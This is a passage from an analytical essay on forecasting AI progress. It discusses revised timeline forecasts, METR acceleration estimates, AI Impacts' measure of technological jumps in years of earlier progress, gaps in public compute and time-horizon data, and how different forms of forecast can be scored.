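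In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Kokotajlo had previously expected this soonest, giving it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

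They calculated that METR's report implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance. That is a serious error for a three-month forecast, and the forecast was again too low. But METR said it would not be surprised if the total acceleration were as low as 1.3-fold. In that case AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, and the model would not have been badly wrong.

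The new dates also vary with the method. Simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the old model that match the 1.7-fold figure gives a median of February 2027. That median is later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May.

The group's latest forecast is close to its original date of 2027, but this does not show that the model titotal criticized was sound. Later events do not change the flaws in the model's equations, and the new dates are still predictions.

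### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, a research group, used years of earlier progress to compare jumps across the history of technology. In *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020), it described a search through nearly forty trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers calculated how far ahead of schedule it was:

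jump in years = (new record − value the old trend predicted) ÷ yearly progress on the old trend

For a trend that grew exponentially, the size of a jump was calculated with logarithms. For example, if a quantity had doubled every ten years and a new invention made it 16 times as large as predicted, the jump would be four doublings, or 40 years.

| Type of jump | Number of events |
|---|---|
| More than 100 years, with a clear earlier trend | 10 |
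| Between 10 and 100 years, with a clear earlier trend | 5 |
| At least 10 years, but with an unclear earlier trend | 48 |

Large jumps are therefore possible. The ten largest clear cases included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. The cases studied are not a fair sample of technology in general, because the researchers chose trends where people had suggested a sudden jump. The last row is a reason for caution about AI, since for most of the apparent jumps the earlier trend was too unclear to tell how surprising they were.

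Even for nuclear weapons, the size of the jump depended on the measure. Their energy per unit of weight was thousands of years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

By this standard, Mythos Preview's lead of four or five months was tiny. But the threshold is very high for a fast-moving field. If AI made ten years of algorithmic progress in one year, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario, it would be nine years ahead of the old trend, just short of the ten that AI Impacts required. A jump that is small in years can still have enormous consequences if an ordinary year already brings a great deal of change.

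### Gaps in the public record

Forecasters who want to predict a jump in capability from a jump in compute need models for which they know both. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found that only 7 of 62 selected systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon as of August 2026. In total, 43 had a compute estimate and 26 had a time horizon.

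METR's measurements and the compute estimates cover different groups of models. Of the models in the sample, METR had measured only closed ones, whose developers do not release the parameters. Compute estimates existed for all 35 open models but only 8 of the 27 closed ones, and for none of the closed models released in 2026. Researchers who fit a line to the seven models with both kinds of data are therefore using an unrepresentative group, and a larger sample of the same kind would not fix that.

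Costa also compared the two versions of METR's time horizons for seven models tested on both. The logarithm of the new horizon rose by 1.206 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old version therefore became about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the logarithms would have risen one for one.

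Over a long range, this changes a multiple a lot. If the slope held throughout, a 100,000-fold rise on the old version would be about a million-fold rise on the new one for the same models. The ends of the confidence interval give about 130,000-fold and 9 million-fold.

Seven models are too few to establish the slope precisely. Costa calculated that a comparison of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. The calculation also treats the old horizons as exact, although they have wide error bars. The interval barely excludes a slope of 1, so the result is only tentative evidence that the scale stretched.

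The figure of 7 out of 62 does not describe AI models in general, because Costa picked the systems for the analysis and did not try to list every release. Adding more open models that METR had never tested would lower the fraction without any loss of information. Among closed models, it is 7 out of 27. The sample does show that there was very little public data for linking compute to task length in August 2026, especially for the newest models, but it does not cover what developers know from their private records.

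Most of the measurements in Costa's records, 52 of 71, are also METR time horizons. If METR's tasks have an unusual feature, it would affect all 52, so they are weaker evidence than 52 results from separate research groups.

### Which forecasts can be scored

The forecasts in this section take four forms, and they differ greatly in how easily anyone can tell whether they were right.

| Form | Example | How to score it |
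|---|---|---|
| A named measure with a range and a date | METR's 80% time horizon will be 5 to 9 hours at the end of 2026 | See whether the result falls in the range |
| Years of progress at a stated rate | Anthropic's models will make two years of progress in one, at the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 | Divide the gain by the earlier yearly gain |
| A concrete task | AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 | See whether it happened, and compare this with the stated probability |
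| A bare multiple | AI will be 10,000 times smarter than people | There is no agreed way |

A forecast that gives a range and a date is the easiest to check. One result isn't enough to judge a forecaster, but over many forecasts, about 90% of the results should fall inside the ranges that the forecaster was 90% sure of. The measure can still cause problems, since FrontierMath scores can't exceed 100% and METR changed its tasks twice in 2026. Costa therefore recommends naming the version of the benchmark, the tools a model may use and how much compute it may use on each answer. Changing any of these can raise a score even if the model is no better.

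Measuring progress in years is useful when a benchmark might be replaced, because a forecaster can make the same comparison on a new one. But it requires measuring both the old and new rates of progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so the choice of method could determine whether a forecast of "two years in one" was right.

Forecasts about a concrete task avoid the problem of units. Forecasters commonly grade them with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Todd's 7% for a Millennium Prize problem scores (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. By Todd's account, former Google chief Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted AI's success in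 mathematics. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". A year later it was clear that Schmidt had been right. But a task marks only one point on the scale of progress, so completing it reveals little about how far beyond that point a model has gone.

A forecast stated as a multiple can be scored if it specifies a quantity and a period, as in "five times more training compute a year." A forecast of "100,000 times more effective compute in the year after AI takes over AI research" is harder to score, because people would have to agree on when that year began and which older method to use as the reference.

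A forecast of "10,000 times smarter" can't be checked against results. Todd's numbers were specific enough to check, so he could see that he had misjudged both the trend and the shape of benchmark scores. By his account, he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts after that were more accurate.
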